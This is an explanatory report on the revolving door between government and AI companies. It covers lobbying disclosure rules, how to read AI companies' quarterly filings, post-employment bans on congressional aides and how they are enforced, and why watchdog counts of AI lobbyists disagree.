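# Watchdog Reports and Ethics Rules on the AI Policy Revolving Door

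## What lobbying filings reveal about former officials at AI companies

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies or lobbying firms that government decisions affect. A typical example in AI policy is a White House official, or a congressional aide who worked on technology bills, joining a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of these people then lobby their former colleagues. American law allows such moves but limits what some former officials may do for a time afterwards. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 also requires lobbyists' employers to register and file reports.

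Four watchdog groups come up often in arguments about these moves. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy organization that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, refuses corporate money and campaigns for strict AI rules. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group, scrutinizes executive-branch appointees, including Democrats. The Tech Transparency Project investigates large technology companies. It began as the Google Transparency Project, which Google's rival Oracle acknowledged funding in 2016. OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan research group, compiles lobbying and campaign-finance records.

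Watchdog groups object that a company which hires a former official gains access to the people who will regulate it, and perhaps a friend in a later administration. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) covers people the group expects to hold power again under a future Democratic president. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* argues more broadly that AI regulation should reflect the public interest and not corporate influence. Employers answer that Congress needs the expertise. "They want to be educated," Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said of lawmakers in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Former aides also know procedure, such as when a committee can still amend a bill. But expertise and access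 are hard to separate. In the same story, Varun Krovi, who lobbied for an AI safety group, called educating lawmakers "a powerful way to establish and solidify your relationship" with members and staff.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate run the disclosure system. Their manual, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), explains the system's terms but does not have the force of law. The basic unit is the lobbying contact, which is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, rules, policy or other matters named in the Act. A company that employs its own lobbyists counts as its own client.

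In Congress, "covered official" includes every Member and the staff of Member, committee and leadership offices. The executive-branch list is much narrower. It includes the President, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, the top five levels of agency leadership, generals, admirals and the political appointees known as Schedule C employees. It generally excludes career members of the Senior Executive Service, so an AI company can try to influence a senior career official at the Commerce Department without making a lobbying contact.

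Some communications with covered officials do not count as lobbying contacts either. An AI contractor makes no lobbying contact when its engineers send the Pentagon technical information that a contract requires, but it does make one when it argues for a new award. Routine questions about the status of a bill are normally exempt too, but the guidance is less lenient with former officials. In one example, a former chief of staff who now works at a law firm calls the Member she used to work for and asks only about the status of a bill. The Clerk and the Secretary presume that her client expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the Member.

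A person is a lobbyist for a particular client only if they make more than one lobbying contact for that client and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Lobbying activities include the contacts and the research, planning and drafting behind them. Two phone calls in one afternoon can satisfy the contact test, so in practice the 20% test usually determines who counts as a lobbyist.

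Registration also depends on how much is spent on lobbying. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organization with in-house lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter. These amounts took effect in January 2025 and are adjusted for inflation every four years, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). The thresholds matter to startups and small consultancies, but OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026 by the count in Quartz (2026), about 75 times the in-house limit.

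The firm or employer, not the individual lobbyist, must file the registration (form LD-1) within 45 days of taking someone on to lobby or of that person's second lobbying contact, whichever comes first. After that, it must file a quarterly report (LD-2) within 20 days of the end of each quarter. A company that has already registered adds a new lobbyist to its next quarterly report, so someone who starts lobbying in early January may not appear in public records until April 20.

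For each lobbyist, the filer must also list every "covered official position" (a past job as a covered official) that the person held in the 20 years before first lobbying for that client. Congress extended this period from two years to 20 in 2007, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Because the list of covered executive-branch officials is narrow, a career senior executive who leaves an agency for an AI company can register as a lobbyist and properly leave the column for past posts blank.

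### One quarterly report, field by field

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers January to March of that year. Anthony Cimino, one of the company's lobbyists, signed it on April 20, the filing deadline.

On lobbying disclosure forms, lobbying firms enter their income on line 12 and organizations enter their expenses on line 13, where Anthropic reported $1,560,000. The figure is a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' guidance, it must include what the company pays outside lobbying firms. Those firms also report the fees as income, so adding their income to the company's expenses counts the fees twice.

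Line 15 holds a code for a general issue area, and each code has its own page. Anthropic used three codes: computer industry, science and technology, and defense. Line 16 lists specific issues, and Anthropic's computer-industry page has sixteen entries. Some are fairly precise, such as one that lists H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act, and identifies Anthropic's interest as export controls and model distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Others, like "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could cover almost any AI policy issue. OpenAI gave less detail. Its entire description on the computer-industry page for the last quarter of 2025 is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" (U.S. Senate, *LD-2 Disclosure Form*, 2026).

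Line 17 lists the institutions that the lobbyists contacted. Anthropic selected the House, the Senate and the White House Office. The form has no space for the name of a Member, an aide or a committee, so a reader cannot tell whether a former aide contacted a former boss. It has only one field for total spending, so the $1.56 million is not divided among the sixteen subjects. It also has no field for whether the company supported or opposed a bill.

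In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier examined a report on lobbying for Microsoft in late 2024. The report listed $60,000 in fees and three lobbyists. cainhillier found their work histories on LinkedIn, and one had spent eight years working with Senator Mitch McConnell. But the report listed AI on the same line as cloud computing, privacy, supply chains and surveillance law, and cainhillier could not tell which of these the lobbyists had prioritized or whom they had spoken to.

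Line 18 is where the revolving door shows. Anthropic listed seven lobbyists and gave past posts for three of them:

- Cimino worked for the Financial Services Committee from August 2007 to February 2012.
- Benjamin Merkel spent twelve years with Senator Patty Murray, rising from staff assistant to legislative director, and then worked at the White House as a liaison to the Senate until January 2025.
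- Justin Maturo was deputy chief of staff to Representative Derek Tran until January 2026. The entry goes back through the Defense Department and other House offices to an internship in 2007, in abbreviations such as "DepCOS RepTran(Jan25Jan26)".

Maturo's House job ended in the same quarter that Maturo started lobbying for an AI company, which is the kind of timing watchdogs look for. But the filing does not show that Maturo contacted anyone in Congress, because filers must list every lobbyist who did any lobbying activity in the quarter, even one who only prepared material for others. The form also has no field for former salary, which helps determine whether a congressional aide faces a cooling-off period, the time after leaving government during which a former official may not lobby certain officials for someone else.

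Anthropic's next *Lobbying Report* (2026), for April to June, lists the same seven lobbyists but leaves the column for past government posts blank for all of them. This is allowed because a filer has to list a lobbyist's past posts only once for each client, so a blank is weak evidence that someone never held such a post. Mary Croghan's entry is blank in both quarters, yet according to the website Legis1, Croghan has three and a half years of House experience and was among Anthropic's lobbyists by the third quarter of 2025. Checking a lobbyist's past posts therefore requires finding the first filing that lists that person for the client. It also requires checking filings by outside firms, which report their own lobbyists separately. According to Legis1, Aquia Group, Tower 19 and Continental Strategy have all worked for Anthropic.

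The second-quarter report is more informative about who lobbied on which issues, because Anthropic used seven issue codes and varied the names listed under them. Only Cimino and Leah Graham appear on the consumer-issues page, which lists two bills, the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act. The report also added the Commerce and Treasury departments to the list of institutions contacted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), covering the new disclosures, said company lobbyists had "met with" lawmakers and officials. The form alone supports only "contacted", since an email counts as contact.

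### The policy lead who spends 15% of the time on lobbying

Suppose an AI company hires a former committee aide as "policy lead". The aide works 520 hours in a quarter (13 weeks of 40 hours), spending 12 on calls and meetings with former colleagues about an AI bill and 66 on the memos and talking points for those conversations. Together, these take 78 hours, or 15% of the aide's time. The other 442 hours go to state legislation, conference talks and the company's own usage policies.

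The aide has made far more than one lobbying contact but is 26 hours short of the 104 hours of lobbying that would make up 20% of the aide's time. The company therefore need not list the aide as a lobbyist, and the aide's old committee job appears in no filing. The U.S. House of Representatives' guidance gives a very similar example, in which a lawyer who makes lobbying contacts but spends 15% of her time for a client on lobbying is not a lobbyist for that client.

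If the company has registered because of other employees, it must include the lobbying share of the aide's salary and travel in the total lobbying expenses it reports. If nobody else there qualifies as a lobbyist, the company does not have to register or report that spending.

The 15% figure depends on how the company classifies the aide's hours, and the LDA has no special record-keeping rules. If 30 of the remaining hours went on background reading meant for use in later meetings, they would count as lobbying activity. The total would then be 108 hours, just under 21%, and the company would have to list the aide, even if this happened in only one quarter. Outsiders never see the timesheets, and they can't tell from the filings how many former officials fall below the threshold, because the filings don't list them.

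### How often filers leave out past jobs, and what happens to them

GAO's annual audit is the best check on lobbyists who do appear in the filings. In its latest audit, from June 2026, GAO drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Its staff looked up the listed lobbyists' careers on firms' websites and in LegiStorm, a database of congressional staff, and asked the filers about apparent gaps. They estimated that about 22% of reports may have failed to disclose a covered official position properly, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points.

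The 22% figure is the share of reports with an omission, not the share of former officials who hide their past. The 101 reports covered 247 lobbyists, and one omission was enough to mark a report. But the total also includes reports whose lobbyists never held a government post, so the failure rate among reports that had something to disclose is probably higher than 22%. GAO also acknowledges that it may not have found every past post.

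Roll Call's *GAO* (2022) put the figure at about 35% for 2021, and GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) put it at 21%. The drop may not reflect real progress, because GAO found no statistically significant change from earlier years, and samples of about a hundred reports are too small to detect any but a large change. The results also provide little information about AI companies in particular, since the latest sample included the AI software company C3.AI but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The audit did not cover people who should have registered but never did.

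Anyone who knowingly breaks the LDA, or knowingly fails to correct a defective filing within 60 days of a notice, risks a civil fine of up to $200,000. Anyone who does either "knowingly and corruptly" can go to prison for up to five years. The Clerk and the Secretary cannot impose these penalties themselves, so they write to the filer, wait 60 days, and then refer the case to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia.

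GAO found that that office had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and that lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46% of those cases by December 2025. Officials reported no civil or criminal enforcement action against any lobbyist in 2025. They told GAO that they had enough authority and resources, with one full-time coordinator, three part-time paralegals and prosecutors on call. The usual consequence of a missing report is a reminder. Since 2025 reminders have gone out by automatic email, which officials say lobbyists generally answer faster than letters or phone calls. Because all of the referrals concerned missing reports, the figures do not cover a different kind of violation, in which a lobbyist files on time but leaves out a former job. In the audit sample, filers amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

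## What a congressional aide may do in the first year at an AI company

The LDA makes companies disclose lobbying but doesn't prohibit it. The limits on former aides come from a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, and from the Senate's own conflict-of-interest rule. These restrict contact with certain people in Congress during a one-year cooling-off period, but not where an aide may work. A staffer who drafted an AI bill on Friday can start at OpenAI on Monday, whatever their salary or office in Congress. Whether a particular contact is allowed depends on what the aide earned, which office the aide left, and what the aide did.

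### Pay

The statute applies to staff of Member, committee and leadership offices who earned at least 75% of a Member's salary. Members earn $174,000, so the sum is:

0.75 × $174,000 = $130,500 a year, or $10,875 a month

An aide is a covered former employee if they earned the 2026 post-employment rate or more for at least 60 days in their last 12 months of service. The House Ethics Committee's *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026) sets out that rate.

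An aide can trigger the ban by accident, because two months of pay at the threshold rate are enough, even if the raise was temporary. If an office gives an aide earning $120,000 a year a bonus by adding $1,000 to the monthly rate in November and December, the aide's pay reaches $11,000 in both months and the ban applies. A single lump sum of $2,000 would not trigger it, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024). The committee also adds together an aide's salaries from different House offices and counts federal civil-service and military pensions. A retired officer who advises a Member on military AI could therefore be subject to the ban on a fairly modest House salary.

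Members' pay has been $174,000 since 2009, and Congress blocked the raise scheduled for fiscal 2026. The post-employment rate has stayed flat with it, and the Senate Ethics Committee's *Employment Negotiations and Recusal Quick Reference* (2020) gives the same $130,500. By contrast, the salary at which House staff must file financial disclosures follows the general federal pay scale and rose from $147,649 in 2024 to $151,661 in 2026. An aide who earned $120,000 in 2023 and got a 3% raise every year would have passed the post-employment rate in 2026 without a promotion. The ban therefore covers increasingly junior staff, although Congress has not voted to extend it.

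A higher threshold, $197,200 in 2026, applies to employees of support bodies such as GAO, the Congressional Budget Office and the Library of Congress. Covered former employees may not lobby the body they left.

### Chamber and office

In the House, the ban follows the office:

- Former personal staff may not lobby the Member they worked for or that Member's staff.
- Former committee staff may not lobby the committee's current members and employees, or any Member who sat on the committee during the aide's last 12 months there. This applies to every subject, including those outside the committee's jurisdiction.
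- Former leadership staff may not lobby current House leaders or their staff.

They may immediately lobby everyone else in the House and the entire Senate. An aide who worked in two offices during their last year in the House can have two cooling-off periods with different end dates. In one of the House Ethics Committee's examples, an aide leaves a Member's office on June 30 and a committee on December 30. The aide may lobby the Member from July 1 of the following year, but must wait until December 31 of that year to lobby the committee.

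The Senate's rule is stricter than the House's. For a year, a covered former Senate employee may not lobby any Senator or Senate employee, even in offices the former employee never dealt with. In 2007, Congress broadened the lobbying ban for senior Senate staff but kept the narrower ban for House staff.

Senate Rule XXXVII, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Rule XXXVII Conflict of Interest*, also restricts aides paid below the post-employment rate. For one year, former personal staff may not lobby their old Senator or that Senator's staff, and former committee staff may not lobby their old committee. The Senate Ethics Committee adds that personal staff who did substantive committee work, such as helping to draft committee bills, may not lobby that committee either. Monitoring a committee for a Senator does not count as substantive work.

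Rule XXXVII applies only if the former aide registers as a lobbyist or joins an employer that has a registered lobbyist, in-house or on retainer. It defines lobbying as almost any communication meant to influence an issue before Congress, with no minimum share of working time. A policy lead who spends 15% of the time on lobbying, and so appears in no LDA filing, would still be bound by the rule at a company with registered lobbyists, such as Anthropic. The text of the rule would not apply to a lower-paid aide at a startup with no lobbyists. But the Senate Ethics Committee's quick reference states the ban without this condition, so an aide in that position would do well to ask the committee first.

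The House has no equivalent rule. The House Ethics Committee writes that E, an aide below the threshold who has just left Member V's office, "may immediately lobby V or any other Member for any client." *Ask The Experts* (2023), a column for employers by the lobbying-compliance firm State and Federal Communications, gives the same answer.

### What counts as a contact

A covered former employee breaks the law by knowingly communicating with, or appearing before, someone on the list of prohibited contacts, on behalf of another person and with the intent to influence official action. The LDA's thresholds don't apply here, so a single phone call is enough, even if it is an unpaid favor. In another of the House Ethics Committee's examples, a former committee aide violates the statute by urging a current committee employee to support funding for a friend's nonprofit.

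The Justice Department reads "communication" broadly, as passing on information with the intent that the recipient attribute it to the former official. A former official who joins a conference call with old colleagues without giving a name is probably communicating, because they will recognize the voice. Sitting silently in a meeting can count as an appearance. Asking for a meeting counts even if the former aide doesn't attend, so a covered aide at an AI company can't send an email introducing the chief executive to the aide's old boss.

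The aide can, however, write the chief executive's talking points. The House Ethics Committee reasons that background advice doesn't carry the risk of improper influence, because the officials being contacted don't know that their former colleague is involved. From the first day, the aide may work full time advising on whom to approach, what the chair wants and which amendment might pass, as long as nobody openly associates the aide's name with the contact.

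The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*, from 2014, describes concern about former officials who cash in on their personal influence and inside knowledge. Under this exception, the law keeps the aide out of meetings, which limits the use of influence but not of knowledge, so an AI company that mainly wants to understand how a committee works loses little during the cooling-off period. The same report gives the case against going further, which is that overly strict limits deter qualified people from government service and can isolate officials from the private sector.

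The exception does not cover work for foreign governments or foreign political parties. For a year, a covered former employee may not advise such a government or party on how to influence a federal official. During that year, a former aide could help an American chip designer argue for looser export controls, but could not help a foreign government make the same argument.

Most of the exemptions depend on the new employer. Employees of state and local governments, accredited nonprofit colleges, charitable hospitals and charitable medical research organizations may contact anyone in Congress immediately on their employer's behalf, though an outside lobbyist for such a college may not. AI companies, think tanks and advocacy groups get no exemption, so a covered aide who joins an AI safety nonprofit faces the same ban as one who joins OpenAI. Wherever they work, former aides may testify under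 oath. They may also meet old colleagues socially and attend a former boss's fundraiser, as long as they don't use the occasion to lobby for someone else.

### Four invented aides

The four aides below are invented. Each goes straight from Congress to an AI company that already has registered lobbyists, and each wants to lobby for that company. Their pay did not change during their last year in Congress.

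| Invented aide | Off limits for one year | Open on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| House legislative aide in a Member's office, $90,000 | Nobody | All of Congress, including the former boss |
| House committee staff director, $165,000 | The committee's members and staff, and Members who sat on it in the director's last 12 months | The rest of the House and the whole Senate |
| Senate legislative aide in a Senator's office, $90,000 | The former boss and the former boss's staff | The rest of the Senate and the whole House |
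| Senate committee staff director, $165,000 | The whole Senate | The whole House |

All four may also lobby the executive branch at once, and all four may advise the company's other lobbyists on any office in Congress.

The House legislative aide is the only one with no restriction, even if the aide wrote the Member's AI bill. The Senate legislative aide earns the same salary but can't contact the old office. If that aide also helped draft AI bills for a committee, the aide can't contact the committee either, and losing that access could hurt the company more.

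The House staff director may not lobby the old committee on any subject, even farm subsidies, but may lobby the Senate committee handling the companion to the old committee's AI bill. The Senate staff director may lobby the House committee. Because a bill has to pass both chambers, each of them can still try to influence it on the first day of the new job.

Because of these differences, the dates in a lobbying filing cannot show on their own that a former aide broke the law. In 2026, for example, a House deputy chief of staff left in January and was lobbying for Anthropic by March. Even if the aide's salary was above the threshold, the ban would cover only lobbying of the offices the aide had worked for.

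### Job talks and restriction dates

While still working for Congress, aides paid above the post-employment rate must notify their chamber's ethics committee within three business days of starting to negotiate with a private employer, under House Rule XXVII and Senate Rule XXXVII.

The House and Senate define the start of job negotiations differently. In the House, negotiation requires communication aimed at an agreement and "active interest on both sides". Sending a résumé doesn't count, and a first interview may not, but a later interview can count even if nobody has mentioned terms. In the Senate, negotiation begins only once the employer has made an offer and the aide is considering it. A Senate aide could therefore go through several rounds of interviews at an AI company while working on AI legislation, without having to notify the committee until the offer arrives. The Senate's general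 ban on conflicts of interest would still apply.

After that point the aide must also step back from matters that pose, or appear to pose, a conflict of interest. The House Ethics Committee gives the example of a senior aide who has accepted a job with an interest group but stays on for three months to train a successor. The group asks the aide to help set up a meeting between its lobbyist and the Member. The aide must refuse and file a recusal statement. Senate staff must also tell their supervising Senator about the negotiations and avoid all contact with the prospective employer on issues of legislative interest to it.

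Outsiders can't check any of this, because staff notices and recusals are confidential in both chambers. The Senate's form is titled *Non-Public Employment Negotiations and Recusal* (2025). Final financial disclosure reports offer a partial way around this for the best-paid House staff. Those paid at an annual rate of at least $151,661 for 60 days in 2026 must file one within 30 days of leaving, listing any job they agreed to take while still on the payroll, the employer's name and the date of the agreement. The reports are available from the House's Legislative Resource Center, according to the Clerk of the House's *Public Disclosure*. The hypothetical House staff director would have to file one, but an aide earning $140,000 a year generally would not.

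The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 requires both chambers of Congress to post the restriction dates publicly. The Clerk of the House's *Post-Employment Notifications* describes a list that anyone can search by name, office or date. The U.S. Senate's *Post Employment Lobbying Restrictions (2023)* is a table of each person's office and the first and last day of the restriction, which the Senate updates every pay period. For example, one former Intelligence Committee aide's restriction ran from January 2, 2024 to January 1, 2025.

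These dates are more reliable than a LinkedIn profile. The year starts when the aide leaves the payroll, which can be weeks after the last day of work if the office pays out unused leave. A missing name suggests that the aide earned less than the threshold, but it could also be a clerical error. A Senate aide whose name is missing may still be subject to the narrower ban in Rule XXXVII.

### Enforcement and the Hampton case

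The ethics committees advise on the statute, but the Justice Department enforces it and is not bound by their advice. Each violation carries a fine and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was willful.

Doug Hampton held one of the two most senior jobs in the office of Senator John Ensign of Nevada until April 30, 2008. He then became a consultant to a Las Vegas airline and a Las Vegas energy company. The Department of Justice's *Former Administrative Assistant to U.S. Senator Charged with Making Prohibited Communications* (2011) describes his indictment. Prosecutors alleged that within a year of leaving, Hampton asked Ensign and his staff to press the Transportation Department over a fuel surcharge and a possible enforcement action against the airline. He also allegedly asked them to help speed up an environmental review for the energy company's coal plant. He had signed a form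 certifying that he had completed training on the ban on such requests.

A grand jury charged Hampton with seven counts, each carrying a maximum of five years in prison. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received a year's probation in September 2012. Frommer reports in *Former aide to Sen. Ensign receives probation* that prosecutors had asked for two years' probation and 200 hours of community service. The judge called the violations "particularly disturbing" but waived a fine because Hampton could not pay.

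The case drew more scrutiny than most illegal phone calls do, because Hampton had quit after learning that his wife and Ensign were having an affair, and the Senate Ethics Committee investigated Ensign's efforts to conceal it. Hampton's is the only prosecution under the statute's congressional provisions in the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflict of Interest Prosecution Surveys Index*, which runs through 2024 and has ten entries under the comparable one-year ban for senior executive officials. The index somewhat understates the total for Congress, because former Representative Robert Ney's case is not under the same heading. Ney pleaded guilty in 2006 to a conspiracy that included violating the ban on former House staff.

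The small number of cases could mean that aides mostly obey the law, which is plausible because the ban is short and advising colleagues is legal. It could also mean that violations seldom come to light, since lobbying reports don't name the officials contacted.

Current officials also take a risk if they accept a forbidden contact. In May 2012, shortly before Hampton pleaded guilty, the Senate Ethics Committee publicly admonished Senator Tom Coburn and a Senate aide over apparent communications with him. It also told Senators and staff to report suspected violations promptly, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Senate Ethics Committee Issues Tough Guidance on Post-Employment Contacts* (2012). The firm doubted that the criminal law covers a person who only receives such a contact. The House Ethics Committee, however, warns that staff who agree to such a meeting could be aiding and abetting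 a violation.

### Members and executive officials

Members of Congress face broader bans than their staff. A former House Member may not lobby either chamber for one year, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Members* (2024). A former Senator may not lobby either chamber for two years. Senators also may not negotiate for a job that involves lobbying until voters have elected their successor.

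Former executive-branch officials come under other parts of the same statute. They may never represent a private party before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. The Congressional Research Service notes that this lifetime ban generally doesn't cover broad policymaking, so it would not normally stop someone who helped write an AI regulation from lobbying on it later. Senior officials may not lobby their old department for one year. Cabinet officers and some top White House staff may not lobby their old department, or senior political officials anywhere in the executive branch, for two years. These cooling-off periods don't stop former executive officials from lobbying Congress immediately. Biden appointees also signed an ethics pledge with further limits, including one on "shadow lobbying", or helping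 others lobby from behind the scenes. *Hiring From the Federal Government*, a law firm's note written before that administration ended, left open whether the pledge would outlast it. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025, so only the statute still restricts former Biden officials. For those who left that day, the one-year ban ended in January 2026, and the two-year ban ends in January 2027.

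## How watchdogs count AI lobbyists and staff moves

Watchdogs measure AI lobbying by counting the lobbyists, clients or dollars in lobbying reports. They separately count people who left government for AI companies. The lobbyists and the former officials are only partly the same people, since many AI lobbyists never held a government job and a former official at OpenAI may never lobby.

### Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists

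In *Generative Influence* (2026), Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen searched lobbying reports filed with the House from 2020 through 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, data centers, and a few related terms such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". About 90% of the lobbyists they found for 2025 turned up in the search for artificial intelligence itself.

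They counted each lobbyist once per year, regardless of how many clients the lobbyist had. They also counted lobbyist–client pairs, so one lobbyist working for five clients counted as five pairs.

| Public Citizen's yearly totals | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lobbyists (people) | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 3,555 | 4,792 | 6,110 | 265% |
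| Clients | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 | 237% |
| Data-center lobbyists (people) | 68 | 74 | 153 | 406 | 497% |

OpenSecrets counted 13,699 federal lobbyists on all issues in 2025, so the 3,570 who lobbied on AI made up 26% of the total, up from 11% in 2022.

Pairs grew faster than people because the average AI lobbyist took on more AI clients:

lobbyists × AI clients per lobbyist = pairs

2022: 1,332 × 1.26 ≈ 1,672

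2025: 3,570 × 1.71 ≈ 6,110

A lobbyist who signs four more AI clients adds four to the count of lobbyist-client pairs but none to the count of people. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count pairs for this reason, and pairs are the better measure of the amount of AI lobbying that clients are buying. Anyone asking how many individuals lobby on AI, or how many of them used to work in government, needs the count of people.

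Most of the growth in lobbyist-client pairs came from new clients. More than three times as many organizations mentioned AI in 2025 as in 2022, while the average number of AI lobbyists per client rose only from 5.5 to 6.0.

Any mention of AI is enough to be counted, so a lobbyist who worked on one AI clause in a tax bill counts the same as one who lobbies for OpenAI all year. Intuit, which makes tax software, has 51 AI lobbyists, the fourth most of any client. Tanglis and O'Grady note that the lobbyists in their count work on many other issues. They also point out that searching for phrases misses some lobbying. A company that reports lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may mean data centers, but the search won't find it.

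Some of the growth is probably relabeling. In Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, said that anyone who had done tech lobbying had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. The totals are consistent with this, since the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238 between 2022 and 2025 while the whole profession grew by only 1,036. New arrivals could have replaced people who left, but much of the increase must have come from existing lobbying practices that added AI to their list of issues.

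Public Citizen also found that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairs in 2025, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the remaining 1,094.

Tanglis and O'Grady go further, writing that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data can't establish that, because lobbying reports don't record which side a client took. Corporate clients also disagree with one another. Public Citizen's definition of a corporate interest covers both OpenAI and the Recording Industry Association of America, a trade group for record companies. The association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and wants to stop Washington from weakening copyright protection in favor of AI developers.

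### Why published figures disagree

Public Citizen's 2024 press release, *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*, gave "more than 3,400 lobbyists" for 2023, while the group's 2026 report gives 2,210 for the same year. The full report behind the press release, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), explains that its 3,410 "lobbyists" are lobbyist-client relationships and that the number of individuals was 2,136. The press release left out that explanation.

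The counts of people still differ slightly (2,136 and 2,210), as do the counts of pairs (3,410 and 3,555). Tanglis and O'Grady added data centers to the search terms, which they warn raises their figures for earlier years.

From 2023 to 2025, the number of people lobbying on AI grew by 62%, and the number of pairs by 72%. Mixing the two reports, by comparing the 3,410 for 2023 with the 3,570 for 2025, would give a growth rate of only 5%.

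The two growth figures for data-center lobbyists have a simpler explanation. The PDF of the 2026 report gives 497% over three years. In the main text of the web version, Tanglis and O'Grady give 449% for the same period, although their key findings on the same page say "nearly 500 percent". The PDF is right:

From 2022: 406 ÷ 68 = 5.97, an increase of 497%

From 2023: 406 ÷ 74 = 5.49, an increase of 449%

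The 449% figure therefore covers growth from 2023 to 2025. Most of the increase came in 2025, when the number rose from 153 to 406.

Public Citizen said in its 2026 press release that software and services companies accounted for 30% of all AI lobbyists. Those companies had 1,448 pairs, which is 24% of all 6,110 pairs but 29% of the 5,016 corporate pairs, so the 30% appears to be a share of corporate lobbying only.

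News coverage added errors. Moore (2026) wrote in *AI Boom on K Street* that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose from 1,672 to 6,110. These figures again count pairs, not people. 6,110 people would be 45% of all federal lobbyists, but the same article correctly gives the share as 26%. The mistake is easy to make because Tanglis and O'Grady write that clients "hired 1,672 lobbyists". Moore also gives 78 data-center lobbyists for 2023, but the report's chart shows 74.

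Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, or one for every two members of Congress. If Fortune added up six company lists, an outside lobbyist who works for both Nvidia and Microsoft would be counted twice. The total also seems to include lobbyists on every subject, not just AI, since Fortune counted 86 for Meta in that one quarter, while Public Citizen found 55 who worked on AI for Meta in all of 2025.

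### Clients and dollars

OpenSecrets found 460 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, an increase of more than 190% over 2022, ABC News reported. Public Citizen found more clients that year, 594, but slower growth, at 95%. The search terms probably explain a good part of the difference. OpenSecrets searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. Public Citizen's longer list of terms also catches companies that were lobbying on self-driving cars or facial recognition before the AI boom, which raises the 2022 total and lowers the growth rate.

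ABC News also gave OpenSecrets' count for 2024 as 462, but the story appeared during 2024, so the figure covers only part of the year and doesn't show that growth had stopped. Public Citizen's total for all of 2024 was 821.

Dollar figures are harder to tie to AI because a lobbying report gives one total for all subjects. Cheng and Tanglis cite an OpenSecrets finding that organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying that year. That sum covers all their lobbying, including the Chamber of Commerce's work on taxes and trade.

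Watchdogs can avoid the problem by counting only companies whose main business is AI. The Project On Government Oversight's news division, POGO Investigates, did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). It put their combined lobbying spending at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier.

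A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies a total of about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) lists $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia that quarter. Those figures add up to $4.42 million, about $1.7 million less than the implied total.

The most likely explanation is that POGO Investigates counted outside lobbying firms' fees twice, by adding them to company totals that already include them. The Revolving Door Project's newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) puts these fees at $1.54 million for Anthropic and $660,000 for OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Together they average $1.1 million a quarter, about two-thirds of the gap, and fees to Nvidia's outside firms could account for the rest. If POGO did count the fees twice,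 the $7.5 million figure is too high, though the growth rates could still be roughly right.

Anthropic's two quarterly totals for the first half of 2026 add up to $3.53 million in lobbying spending, which includes the $1.54 million (about 44%) it paid to outside firms. The newsletter's wording could lead a reader to make the same mistake and count those payments twice, because it reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million "and paid" the firms $1.54 million, which sounds like $5.07 million in all. Even the lower figure is a large increase, since Axios found that Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

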